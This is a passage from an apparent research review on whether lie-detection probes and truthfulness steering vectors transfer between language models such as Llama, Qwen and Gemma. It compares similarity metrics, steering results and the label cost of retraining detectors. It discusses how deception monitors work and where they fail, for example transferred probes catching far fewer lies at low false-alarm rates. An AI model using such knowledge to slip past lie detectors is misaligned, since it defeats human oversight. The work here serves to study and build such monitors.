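| Compared with A | Neighbor score | CKA | AUROC of A's truth probe after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Model D | 1 | 0.22 | 1 |

The neighbor score is perfect for both models because every statement's nearest neighbor is its paraphrase. CKA is high for model C because topic accounts for most of the variation and C encodes topic exactly as A does. But C encodes truth one way in statements about Paris and the opposite way in statements about numbers, so no single direction separates true from false statements on both topics. Model D stretches the two axes differently, which lowers CKA, but a linear map can undo the stretch exactly, so the probe transfers perfectly.

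A mapped linear probe works only if a linear formula applied to the target's activations reproduces the source probe's scores on the texts that matter, and neither measure tests this. Such a formula would exist if every distance between texts were the same in both models, but it can also exist when most distances differ, as long as the models match along the one direction the probe uses. Having the same near neighbors isn't enough, as model C shows. Copying a probe unchanged would also require the models to share axes.

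### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the models learn from different kinds of data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. For their main evidence, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The more capable the language model, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the images a vision model represented as similar.

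If the hypothesis is right, future versions of Llama and Qwen should resemble each other more than today's do, but they won't necessarily share a truth direction. Two models could represent Paris, France and Poland in the same way and still differ in how they encode that a sentence is false.

The hypothesis has since met several objections. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. If two models' activations have nothing to do with each other, the expected CKA is

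√(p_A p_B) / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of texts and *p* is, roughly, the number of directions over which a model's activations spread. With 1,024 texts, two models that each use 100 directions would have a CKA of about 0.10 by chance, and two that each use 400 would have about 0.39. The neighbor score's chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbors, whatever the model's width. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from.

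To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs many times and find the best layer match each time. They take τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and rescale the real score *s* to (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if it is below τ. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, this calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together, but that there is little evidence their overall geometry converges.

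In *From Plato to Aristotle*, an October 2026 reply, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the threshold tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models match best. Suppose a small model's best CKA is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.33. A larger model has a higher best CKA, 0.50, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.30. Its calibrated score is 0.29, so it looks less similar than the small model.

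Something like this seems to have happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend had the same sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) questions the contrast between local and global agreement. The neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so a difference between their results could come from either feature. The paper separates these features by adding a global measure that ignores distances. This measure finds the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs in each model, then counts the links that both models share. After calibration, agreement on this measure also grew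 with ability. Agreement weakened both locally and globally when the distances also had to match. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the global measure mostly repeats the local one.

The neighbor evidence also has a weakness, because the score collapsed when other researchers increased the number of inputs but kept the number of neighbors fixed. Ten neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so adding inputs makes the test much finer. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this change of scale.

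The dispute over convergence has limited bearing on truth probes because it mostly concerns how language models compare with image or video models, whereas Llama and Qwen both learn from text. A single direction can also transfer between models without overall convergence. Sadeghi and Becker's truth probes did so even through maps that fitted the test texts poorly.

Shi and colleagues also prove that two training runs of a simple linear network can end with activations that differ by an invertible linear map, as those of models A and D do. More data doesn't remove the difference, so CKA can stay below 1 however long training continues, but a linear probe can still be transferred between the runs. Their experiments on more realistic networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions, so the theory should be applied to language models with caution.

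### What untrained models show about architecture

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 language models from eight families 800 problems on math, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' internal representations are, was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. The neighbor score was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

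A model with random weights has learned nothing about the world, so high similarity can't be evidence of shared knowledge. Some of the 0.864 may be due to chance, because the activations contain thousands of numbers and there were only 800 problems. But chance can't explain the neighbor score, which would be about 0.006 for unrelated activations. More likely, even a random transformer gives similar activations to texts with similar words and layout. The problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, so random models could share most neighbors by grouping problems from the same benchmark.

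Random weights don't produce a truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about animals. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with the pretrained weights, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. This agrees with Lee and Kondor's control with an untrained network.

A shared architecture can make two models look very similar even if neither has a truth direction. It might still indirectly help them share an encoding of truth, if similar networks tend to find similar solutions in training. But the architectures don't have to match closely, since Llama's truth probe also worked in Gemma, which has a different width and depth.

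Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less similar, the opposite of what the platonic hypothesis predicts. Even if that is true of activations as a whole, training could still make the models' encodings of truth more similar by giving both a truth direction that neither had at the start.

The measured similarity also depends on the layer. In the same paper, the CKA between trained models is 0 at the embedding layer and 0.944 in the middle layers, where most lie probes work. Average CKA falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a probe can first predict whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang infer that findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer. But in another of their comparisons, the CKA for deep layers is 0.917, and Lee and Kondor's safety probes transferred best from Qwen's last layer. A low CKA in late layers is therefore a poor reason to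 rule out transfer.

Usama and Chang also tested a probe for correct answers across models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. The models differ in width, but Usama and Chang don't describe a map between them, so it is unclear what this small gain measures.

### Training text

Experiments that vary the training text while keeping the architecture fixed give the clearest evidence of what makes models' representations similar. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small GPT-style models on either Shakespeare or short children's stories. They cut each collection into 80 blocks and varied how many of them both models saw, from none to all. The more blocks the models shared, the more similar their representations were as measured by CKA, both on text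 like the training data and on Wikipedia text that neither model had seen.

They then trained models on different combinations of stories, computer code, textbooks and other sources. Models with more sources in common were more similar. But they also shared more individual texts, so this test can't show whether the similarity came from the kind of text or from the specific texts. A separate experiment with image classifiers avoided this problem because it trained both models on identical pictures and varied only the labels. For example, one model might learn to name the shape in a picture and the other the digit. CKA rose as the labels had more in common, so what a model learns to predict affects how similar it is to another model even when the data are the same.

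These results support the idea that common web text makes models more alike, and width is much less of a concern because the architecture was fixed. Li and colleagues note that developers of several large models have drawn on the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. But their models were tiny, and they measured overall similarity, not whether the models encode truth in similar ways. Even the models trained on no common blocks of text learned from the same author or the same type of story, so the experiment doesn't show how far similarity falls when the text is very different.

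Experiments that change only the random seed could show how much two models differ by chance. *Logic Before Language* (2026) comes close to this. It trained a model with three seeds on 10 billion tokens each, then used CKA to compare every layer with every other layer of the same model. The resulting patterns had a correlation above 0.99 across seeds, so the three models organize their layers in much the same way, but the experiment didn't compare one model's activations with another's. The runs also appear to have started from the same partly trained layers, which would mean they were not independent in the sense used here.

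None of these experiments compares truth or lie directions between models trained with different seeds or on different texts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that text might produce such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. There are also two other theories.

#### Truthful and untruthful speakers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn to recognize types of speaker. Web sources that are right about vaccines may also tend to be right about the economy and to write in a similar style. Identifying the type of source helps a model predict the next word. A model could then represent "reliable source" as one feature that applies across topics.

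The researchers tested this in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Each equation began with the name of one of four speakers, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, two speakers were nearly always right and two nearly always wrong. In the other, every speaker was right about some operators and wrong about the rest, so there was no generally truthful group. They then trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested the probe on operators it had not seen. The probe did better when the data contained a truthful group, and its results varied widely from run to run when the data did not.

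If real models work this way, two models should have compatible truth directions when their training text has the same groups of reliable and unreliable sources, even if the exact pages differ. A model trained only on carefully selected text might have a weaker truth direction, because that text would contain few unreliable sources to distinguish from reliable ones.

Evidence from a real language model is suggestive but weaker. In Alpaca, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, a probe that read only the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. Fine-tuning on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. However, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model may have learned that pattern. On a second set of misconceptions,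 training on true answers raised the share that human graders judged truthful only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

If the theory is right, a lie-detection direction could track the type of speaker and miss a lie that a model tells in the voice of a reliable source. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the feature represents truth or only the style associated with it.

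#### Synthetic languages

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study how similar representations can arise without any shared sentences. They generate sentences in two artificial languages from a tree of rules. The languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, but have different lower rules, which stand for vocabulary and grammar. A sentence and its translation therefore have the same top of the tree but no words in common.

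One study trained a separate transformer on each language in a pair and compared the two models on translated sentences. The models' nearest neighbors agreed most in the middle layers. Similarity was stronger when the languages shared more rules. In a single model trained on both languages, the similarity between its representations of the two grew with the amount of training data. So two models may not need to see the same documents to become similar, as long as their documents describe the same things.

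A probe did not always transfer, even when the neighbors were similar. In the model trained on both languages, the researchers trained a linear probe for a shared hidden variable on one language and tested it unchanged on the other. It worked only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the languages. Without mixed sentences, more data made little difference. Halving the share of mixed sentences roughly doubled the amount of data needed.

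Two separately trained models never process such sentences together, which is another reason to expect copied probes to fail. Doshi and colleagues didn't fit a linear map between the separate models, but one should exist for the shared variables, because each layer of their idealized network stores its estimates of the hidden variables linearly. Testing this would take little compute, as would a similar test with Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic speakers. One could train two models on different equations from the same speakers, fit a map between them without labels, and check whether a truthfulness probe from one still works in the other. Changing the seed, the speakers or the architecture one at a time would then show which matters most.

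### Size, ability and post-training

A model can't share a feature it hasn't learned, so more capable models should be more likely to share an encoding of truth, at least up to a point. Bakker and Louizos's anchored probes transferred better between more accurate models, though perhaps only because the probes tracked which answer the model chose.

Usama and Chang's results also give some reason to doubt that ability makes models alike. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. Math was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The results show that a high CKA doesn't indicate that two models are right. They don't establish that failure makes models similar, because hard and easy problems may also differ in wording.

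Capable models may also share mistakes. If Llama and Qwen learned the same misconceptions from the same web pages, a truth direction could transfer well between them and mark those misconceptions as true in both. That would be a problem for a fact checker but not for a lie detector, which only needs to detect when a model asserts something it represents as false.

Post-training is the hardest cause to assess. Models may share a representation of whether a simple statement is true, because they learn it from similar text, but differ more in how they represent their own decision to refuse or deceive. The evidence for this difference is indirect, since it comes from Du and colleagues' refusal direction and the jailbreaking probe that failed in Mistral, neither of which concerns lying.

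Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, offer a possible way to find a more widely shared direction for deception. They had a model answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker), and its default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the line along which these averages varied most. This line separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. Probes restricted to the top three such lines usually worked better on new deception datasets than probes trained on the full activations, but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

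If models learn types of speaker from similar web text, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, directions built from role-played characters might also transfer better between models than directions built from a single set of lies. This remains untested, because Mahadik and Skapars used only two Llama models and built the directions separately in each. A direction that detects deceptive characters also may not detect lies told by the default assistant.

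## Steering the second model with a transferred direction

A probe can separate true answers from false ones in Qwen even if Qwen doesn't use that information to answer questions. To test whether Qwen uses it, researchers add the transferred direction to Qwen's activations and check whether its answers change. Truthfulness directions moved between unrelated models have an effect, but a clearly weaker one than the target model's own directions. None of the studies below used a direction from one model to make another lie or stop lying.

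### Detecting without steering

The two-axis example used earlier to compare probes shows how a good probe can be a poor steering direction. In that example, both numbers tend to be higher for true statements, but the first is much noisier. Suppose the model's leaning towards replying "true" equals the first number, and no later layer uses the second. The table shows the effect of a push of length 1 in each of four directions.

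| Direction | Weights | AUROC as a probe | Change in leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second number only | (0, 1) | 0.92 | 0 |
| Fisher discriminant | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0.64 | 1 |

The best probe barely changes the reply because it puts nearly all its weight on the less noisy number, which doesn't affect the reply. The mean difference is a worse probe but changes the reply about 11 times as much.

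Real models aren't divided this neatly, but Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern for truthfulness in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The regularized discriminant, near its best setting as a probe, had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. In Gemma, the mean difference steered well even though its AUROC was 0.60.

### Holding the side effect fixed

A strong enough push changes almost everything a model writes, so two directions should be compared at the same level of disruption. Sadeghi and Becker measured disruption on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences as the average of

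K = Σ p₀(v) log(p₀(v) / p₁(v))

where p₀(v) and p₁(v) are the probabilities of the next token v without and with the push, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the push changes nothing, K is 0.

They tried each direction at six strengths and interpolated to estimate its effect at one fixed K. They set K to the value that the target's own mean difference produced when the push was a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth in Gemma. The resulting values, 0.0013 to 0.0028, are small; changing a probability from 50% to 53% gives a K of about 0.002. Matching K equalizes disruption on Wikipedia text, but not necessarily on the questions themselves.

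The truthfulness effect is the change in a margin, the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. Steering each model with its own mean difference raised this margin by 0.33 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. These increases multiply the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's by roughly 1.4 to 1.8, which often won't change which answer is more likely. The sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words at the end of a review.

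### Truthfulness and sentiment across three models

Sadeghi and Becker then used the maps fitted on Wikipedia text to move each model's mean difference into the other two models, and applied it there with the steering rule. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own mean difference. The last column uses the source model's probe instead of its mean difference.

| Source → target | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Truthfulness, source's probe |
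|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 64% | 93% | 15% |
| Qwen → Llama | 54% | 65% | 40% |
| Llama → Gemma | 44% | 72% | 20% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53% | 70% | 27% |
| Gemma → Llama | 62% | 70% | 56% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69% | 81% | 39% |

All the effects go in the right direction, but most are smaller than the 81% to 91% that mapped probes retain. Although the two percentages measure different things, steering for truthfulness loses more than probing in all six transfers, even on the *d′* scale. The last column shows that someone who has only a lie probe shouldn't expect it to steer another model well.

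Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "I don't know" and checked the models' written answers. Each model's own direction made it abstain on an additional 18% to 44% of the questions it had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but on only 2% to 5% of those it had answered wrongly and consistently. On the inconsistent answers, transferred directions had 30% to 79% of that effect. Steering seems to work mainly on answers the model was already close to abandoning.

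### Gemma and the quality of the maps

Truthfulness directions do worst in Gemma, and the reason isn't clear. The maps into Gemma explained 25% to 26% of the variation on TruthfulQA answers, compared with 13% to 16% for the other maps, so poor overall fit is unlikely to be the reason. But a map could predict the few axes along which Gemma's activations vary most and still miss the smaller differences between true and false answers.

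Gemma's percentages are low partly because its own direction has a strong effect. The transferred directions raised Gemma's margin by about 0.25 and 0.30, more than the 0.18 and 0.20 for transfers into Llama. The effect of Gemma's own direction also depends heavily on the prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the steering prompt and slightly changed its layout, that effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19, while Llama's fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. They didn't repeat the transfers with the new prompt, so Gemma's 44% and 53% may not hold for other prompts.

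The layer may matter too. The effect of Gemma's own direction is 0.37 at layer 18, 0.56 at layer 21 and 0.05 at layer 27, although truth probes work about equally well at all three. A small mismatch between source and target layers could therefore make steering much weaker while barely affecting detection.

We can't tell how much of the loss in the six truthfulness transfers comes from the maps, but it could be most of it. A mapped steering vector has to get the change in thousands of numbers roughly right, whereas a mapped probe only has to reproduce one score. On average, transferred directions had 75% of the effect of the target model's own direction for sentiment and 58% for truthfulness. The maps also fitted the sentiment texts better, as we would expect if they caused part of the loss. But within each concept, a better fit didn't consistently go with stronger steering.

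Refitting the maps on unlabeled questions and answers would help settle this. These texts would have to differ from those used to compute the direction, because otherwise the transfer can succeed automatically.

### When the map reproduces the target's own vector

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) seem to have had this problem in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, where they moved steering vectors for eleven concepts between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The three models were trained independently, although both Llama models come from Meta.

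One of the concepts, hallucination, was tested with questions that contain a false premise and offer two answers, one that corrects the premise and one that accepts it. Llama2's own vector raised the average probability of accepting the premise from 81.4% to 89.6%, and the vectors from the other two models raised it to 89.8%. For all seven concepts tested with two-choice questions, transferred vectors gave results within about two percentage points of those from the target model's own vectors.

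However, Huang and colleagues fitted each map on the same texts they had used to compute the vector. Suppose the map N sends every source activation exactly to the target's activation for the same text, so that N h_A = h_B. The mapped mean difference is then

N Δμ_A = (average of h_B over positive texts) − (average of h_B over negative texts) = Δμ_B

This is the target model's own vector, regardless of what the two models have in common. A least-squares map can usually fit this perfectly when there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, and these models' activations contain several thousand numbers.

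Huang and colleagues also fitted maps on texts about a different concept, which avoids the problem. The table shows the results for happiness. Another language model rated the replies from 0 to 10 on how well they expressed the emotion.

| Source → target | No steering | Target's own vector | Map from the same texts | Map from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 9.16 | 6.34 |
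| Llama3.1 → Llama2 | 5.56 | 8.52 | 8.92 | 5.72 |
| Llama2 → Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.32 | 3.88 |
| Llama3.1 → Qwen2 | 3.82 | 7.04 | 7.66 | 7.42 |
| Llama2 → Llama3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 9.34 | 6.68 |
| Qwen2 → Llama3.1 | 5.51 | 8.74 | 7.72 | 7.72 |

With the second kind of map, two vectors did almost nothing and one worked as well as the target model's own vector. For fear, only one of the six raised the score by more than 0.3 points. Hallucination vectors still worked in Llama2 (87% and 90%). In Qwen2, the vector from Llama2 kept about three quarters of the effect, but the one from Llama3.1 had no effect.

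Huang and colleagues conclude that different concepts share one transformation between models, but their results are too uneven to support this. The failures don't show that the models differ either, because a transformation fitted on texts about one narrow concept is probably a poor one.

Huang and colleagues' controls do show that a map is necessary. When they added Llama3.1's hallucination vector to Llama2 without a map, the probability that Llama2 would go along with the premise fell from 81% to 52%. With random maps, it fell to between 50% and 51%. Llama2 was then choosing more or less at random, as one would expect after a strong push in a meaningless direction. This is why the side effect matters, but they didn't hold it fixed. They used a strength of 1 for the two-choice concepts and chose strengths by hand for the emotions.

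### Small models steering larger ones

Two other studies had more consistent success, but only within model families. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) mapped vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For the base models, they fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text, so the fitting couldn't reproduce the larger model's own vector in the way just described. In one example, a vector for mentioning dogs made the larger model continue an unrelated passage by mentioning a dog-catcher and fleas.

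On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the larger model's answers under transferred vectors correlated highly with its answers under its own vectors. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because both sets of answers come from the same model and the same questions and would correlate even if neither vector had much effect. Bello and colleagues also add the map's offset to each transferred vector, although the offset should cancel. They limit their hypothesis to models with a common tokenizer and similar training data, and leave open whether vectors transfer between model families. They note that concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

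Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted the map without running either model on any text. A model's output matrix contains one vector per token, and adding a token's vector to the final activation makes that token more likely. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map between the two models' vectors for 100,000 tokens. Since each layer adds to the activation it receives, they reasoned that the same map might work for vectors added in earlier layers.

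In most of Lee and colleagues' tests, steering vectors taken from one model also worked in another. Vectors from Llama3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion model much as its own vectors did, for behaviors that included hallucination and sycophancy. Vectors transferred between GPT-2 models of different sizes also reduced toxic text. But Meta says it made the two smaller Llama models partly by pruning the 8-billion one, so those models aren't independent. The GPT-2 models were trained separately but share a developer, a tokenizer and training text. The method needs tokens that are in both models' vocabularies. Llama and Qwen share many tokens, so the method could be tried between them, but Lee and colleagues tested no such pair.

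### Two failures

The only result here that concerns lying is Nyoma's unsuccessful attempt to steer a single model. Adding the deception direction to the activations for honest prompts produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in 8 attempts. Subtracting it from the activations for deceptive prompts did not restore the true answer in any of 8 attempts. Nyoma concludes that the direction can be used to detect deception but not to control it.

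Eight failed attempts are too few to show that steering doesn't work. If it worked 30% of the time, all eight attempts would still fail in about 6% of experiments. The incoherent output also suggests that the steering was too strong or applied in the wrong place. Elsewhere in the paper, Nyoma describes extracting the truth from a deceptive model as "real but modest", so steering may not have failed completely.

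Still, the failure fits the suspicion that Nyoma's probes detect the role-play prompt. If the direction mostly represents "this is a fiction game", adding it would not be expected to make the model name a wrong capital. Removing it would not be expected to stop the model from lying either, because the instruction to lie is still in the prompt.

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) inserted activations from Pythia-160M into Pythia-410M while both models processed the same questions. They wanted to see whether the smaller model's intermediate reasoning would help the larger one. The two models belong to the same family but were trained separately. The predicted and real activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

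| Change to Pythia-410M's activations | Replies containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Add a small amount of the mapped activation | 9.3% |
| Replace with the mapped activation | 0.3% |
| Replace, after correcting the length | 0.8% |
| Replace with its own activation | 8.8% |

The gain from adding the transferred direction has a confidence interval of −0.4 to +1.3 percentage points, so it may be zero. Zhang and Xin scaled the addition by 0.01, which may have been too small to have much effect. Replacing the activations was a strong enough test, and it ruined the answers.

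The Pythia result is weak evidence against a shared truth direction, because Zhang and Xin moved whole activations rather than a concept, and the larger model rarely answered correctly to begin with. Chen and colleagues got better results with a similar replacement in GPT-2. The Pythia result is mainly a reason to be cautious about cosine similarity. Activations for different texts often point in similar directions, so a map can get a high cosine similarity largely by predicting the average activation.

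A low cosine can also be misleading, because a transferred direction may still steer the second model. Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. These directions had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect.

### What steering adds to the case for a shared encoding

Adding a mapped truthfulness direction raised the probability of true answers in all six transfers between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, even though the maps were fitted without truth labels. Detection can't provide this evidence, because it can succeed with a feature that the target model represents but doesn't use to produce its answers. Adding a direction that only matched such a feature shouldn't have this effect. The result therefore makes it more likely that the models share some part of the process that leads them to favor true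 answers.

That part may not represent truth. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to be worded more cautiously than the popular myths used as false answers, so a direction that favors cautious wording would also raise the margin. Steering on plain facts, where the true and false answers differ only in a name or number, would be a better test.

Failed steering is much harder to interpret than successful steering. The map between the models may be poor, the direction may have been added at the wrong layer, or the second model may represent truth in the same way as the first, but that direction may not affect its answer. A lie probe depends only on the representation, so it could transfer well between two models even if no steering vector does.

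The most informative experiment on lying would use lies that happen to be true, such as Qwen answering "Canberra" when it believes that Australia's capital is Sydney. If a direction from Llama acts on honesty, adding it should make Qwen answer "Sydney", which is false. If the direction acts on factual truth or cautious wording, Qwen should still answer "Canberra".

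## Transferring a detector or training a new one

Someone with a working lie detector for Llama who wants one for a newly released Qwen model should usually train a new probe. Transferring the old probe takes little work, but it saves less than expected because the labeled texts used to train it can often be reused. Transfer makes most sense when those texts are unavailable or when the new model was derived from the old one. In either case, the detector needs a new cutoff and a test on lies from the new model.

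### What each option needs

| Option | Labels for training | Unlabeled text | Access to activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the probe unchanged (descendants only) | None | None | New model |
| Move it with a linear map | None | About 10,000 texts or more, run through both models | Both models |
| Use anchors | None from the new model | 300 to 600 anchor prompts, run through both models | Both models |
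| Train a new probe | Hundreds to thousands | None | New model |

All four also need ordinary text from the new model to set the cutoff, and a test set of its lies and honest answers.

The anchor method needs a probe trained on similarities to anchors, so someone with an ordinary Llama probe would have to retrain it in Llama using the original labels. With those labels, they could often train a probe in Qwen directly.

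The amount and type of text used to fit a linear map both affect how well a probe transfers. Lee and Kondor moved five safety probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B and got an average AUROC of 0.76 with 5,000 paired texts and 0.84 with 20,000. When they fitted the map on movie reviews alone, the sentiment probe reached 0.97 but the toxicity probe only 0.60. They conclude that the text should come from the setting where the detector will run. That is sensible advice, but using only 5,000 reviews may explain part of the toxicity probe's low score, and Sadeghi and Becker's truth probes transferred fairly well with Wikipedia text.

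### Whether transfer saves labels

Lee and Kondor report that transferred probes reach an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 without any labels from the target, often matching new probes trained on 500 target labels. This comparison covers only toxicity and sentiment.

| Target | Property | Transferred, no labels | Transferred, adjusted with 25 labels | New probe, 25 labels | New probe, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
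| Qwen2.5-3B | Toxicity | 0.952 | 0.906 | 0.705 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Sentiment | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.877 | 0.685 | 0.912 |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment | 0.972 | 0.965 | 0.846 | 0.975 |

In Mistral, the only target model from another developer, the transferred probes and the 500-label probes perform about equally well. No such comparison exists for truth, lying or jailbreaking, and the jailbreaking probe transferred poorly to Mistral. Adjusting the transferred probe with 25 labels made it worse in all four cases, so a small set of labels is better used for testing.

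The limit of 500 labels is also somewhat artificial. Lee and Kondor fitted the map on texts from the original probes' training sets, which were already labeled. Whether a comment is toxic doesn't depend on the model, so they could have trained Mistral's own probe on the same labels without labeling any more texts.

Truth labels for statements that a model merely reads can also be reused, since "Paris is in Poland" is false whichever model processes it. Labels for lies are harder to reuse because they depend on what the model believes, but many lie datasets consist of scripted replies about well-known facts. A researcher can ask Qwen the same questions neutrally, drop any it gets wrong, and run the remaining scripted replies through it.

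Qwen may not lie in the same situations where Llama lied without instructions, so a new Qwen probe for such lies would need new labels. Producing them would take a lot of work, so transfer would save the most effort here, but nobody has shown that it works for these lies. Transfer can also help when the original texts are confidential and only the probe can be shared. The recipient wouldn't need access to Llama, since a list of harmless texts with the Llama probe's scores is enough to fit the new probe.

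### How many labels a new probe needs

In October 2026, Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how probes improve with more labels. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels for each of six tasks. Their measure is the error E = 1 − AUROC. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, they found that

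E(N) = A N^(−α)

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

E(N) is the lowest error the probe reaches with plenty of labels. With no labels the error is 0.5, and it falls towards E(N) as the number of labels, D, grows. For true and false statements in Qwen2.5 models, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. Doubling the model's size therefore lowers E(N) by about 14%. Probes on larger models also need fewer labels. To get halfway from an error of 0.5 to E(N), the probe needed 8,200 labels on the model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 on the one with 72 billion.

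These formulas give a rough price for a transferred probe. Rearranging the second one shows that a new probe with D labels has a share

r = D√N / (B + D√N)

of the above-chance AUROC it would have with unlimited labels. This is the retention formula with the best trainable probe as the reference. Solving for D gives

D = r / (1 − r) × B / √N

| Model | Labels needed for r = 85% | Labels needed for r = 95% |
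|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7,000 | 23,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2,300 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (B = 400) | 760 | 2,500 |

A mapped truth probe with 85% retention would thus replace several hundred to several thousand labels, and fewer in larger or newer models. The table is only accurate to an order of magnitude. The formula's typical error is about 0.03 in AUROC for Qwen2.5. It also describes a probe that reads every layer and token, whereas a linear probe on the last token approaches its own floor with fewer labels.

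The several thousand labels needed to train a new probe for false statements can be generated automatically. Wu and Wei built their million truth labels from a public database by swapping the correct answer in each fact for a wrong one, and they could use the same labeled examples for all 20 models. Training a new probe of this kind therefore mostly takes computing time.

These results don't show what it takes to build a lie detector, because the models read prepared texts instead of telling lies. Many of the facts in those texts are obscure, such as which branch of the US military Bruce Darnell served in, so part of the error floor probably reflects facts the model hasn't learned. The floor could be lower for lies, since a model that lies has learned the fact it is concealing, but labeled lies are harder to produce than false sentences.

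The laws can also predict how well a probe will work before anyone trains it. When fitted on at least three smaller models from a family, they predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This helps with a new size of Qwen but not with the first model in a new family.

Training a probe on a large model takes fewer labels but more computation per example. Bakker and Louizos moved an anchored probe for correct answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. Its AUROC on general-knowledge questions was 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model. Developing a probe on a small model could therefore save computing time, although the probe they moved may mostly detect which answer the model is about to choose.

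### Why AUROC flatters a transferred probe

Suppose again that the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the transferred probe has 0.90, a retention of 85%. The gap between them is much larger for a monitor that has to keep false alarms rare.

As before, we assume that the scores for honest answers and for lies are bell-shaped with the same spread. If we rescale them so that honest answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, lies have mean d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). A cutoff of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest answers and a share Φ(d′ − 2.33) of lies.

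- At an AUROC of 0.97, d′ is 1.414 × 1.88 = 2.66, and the cutoff catches Φ(0.33), or 63%.
- At an AUROC of 0.90, d′ is 1.414 × 1.28 = 1.81, and the cutoff catches Φ(−0.52), or 30%.

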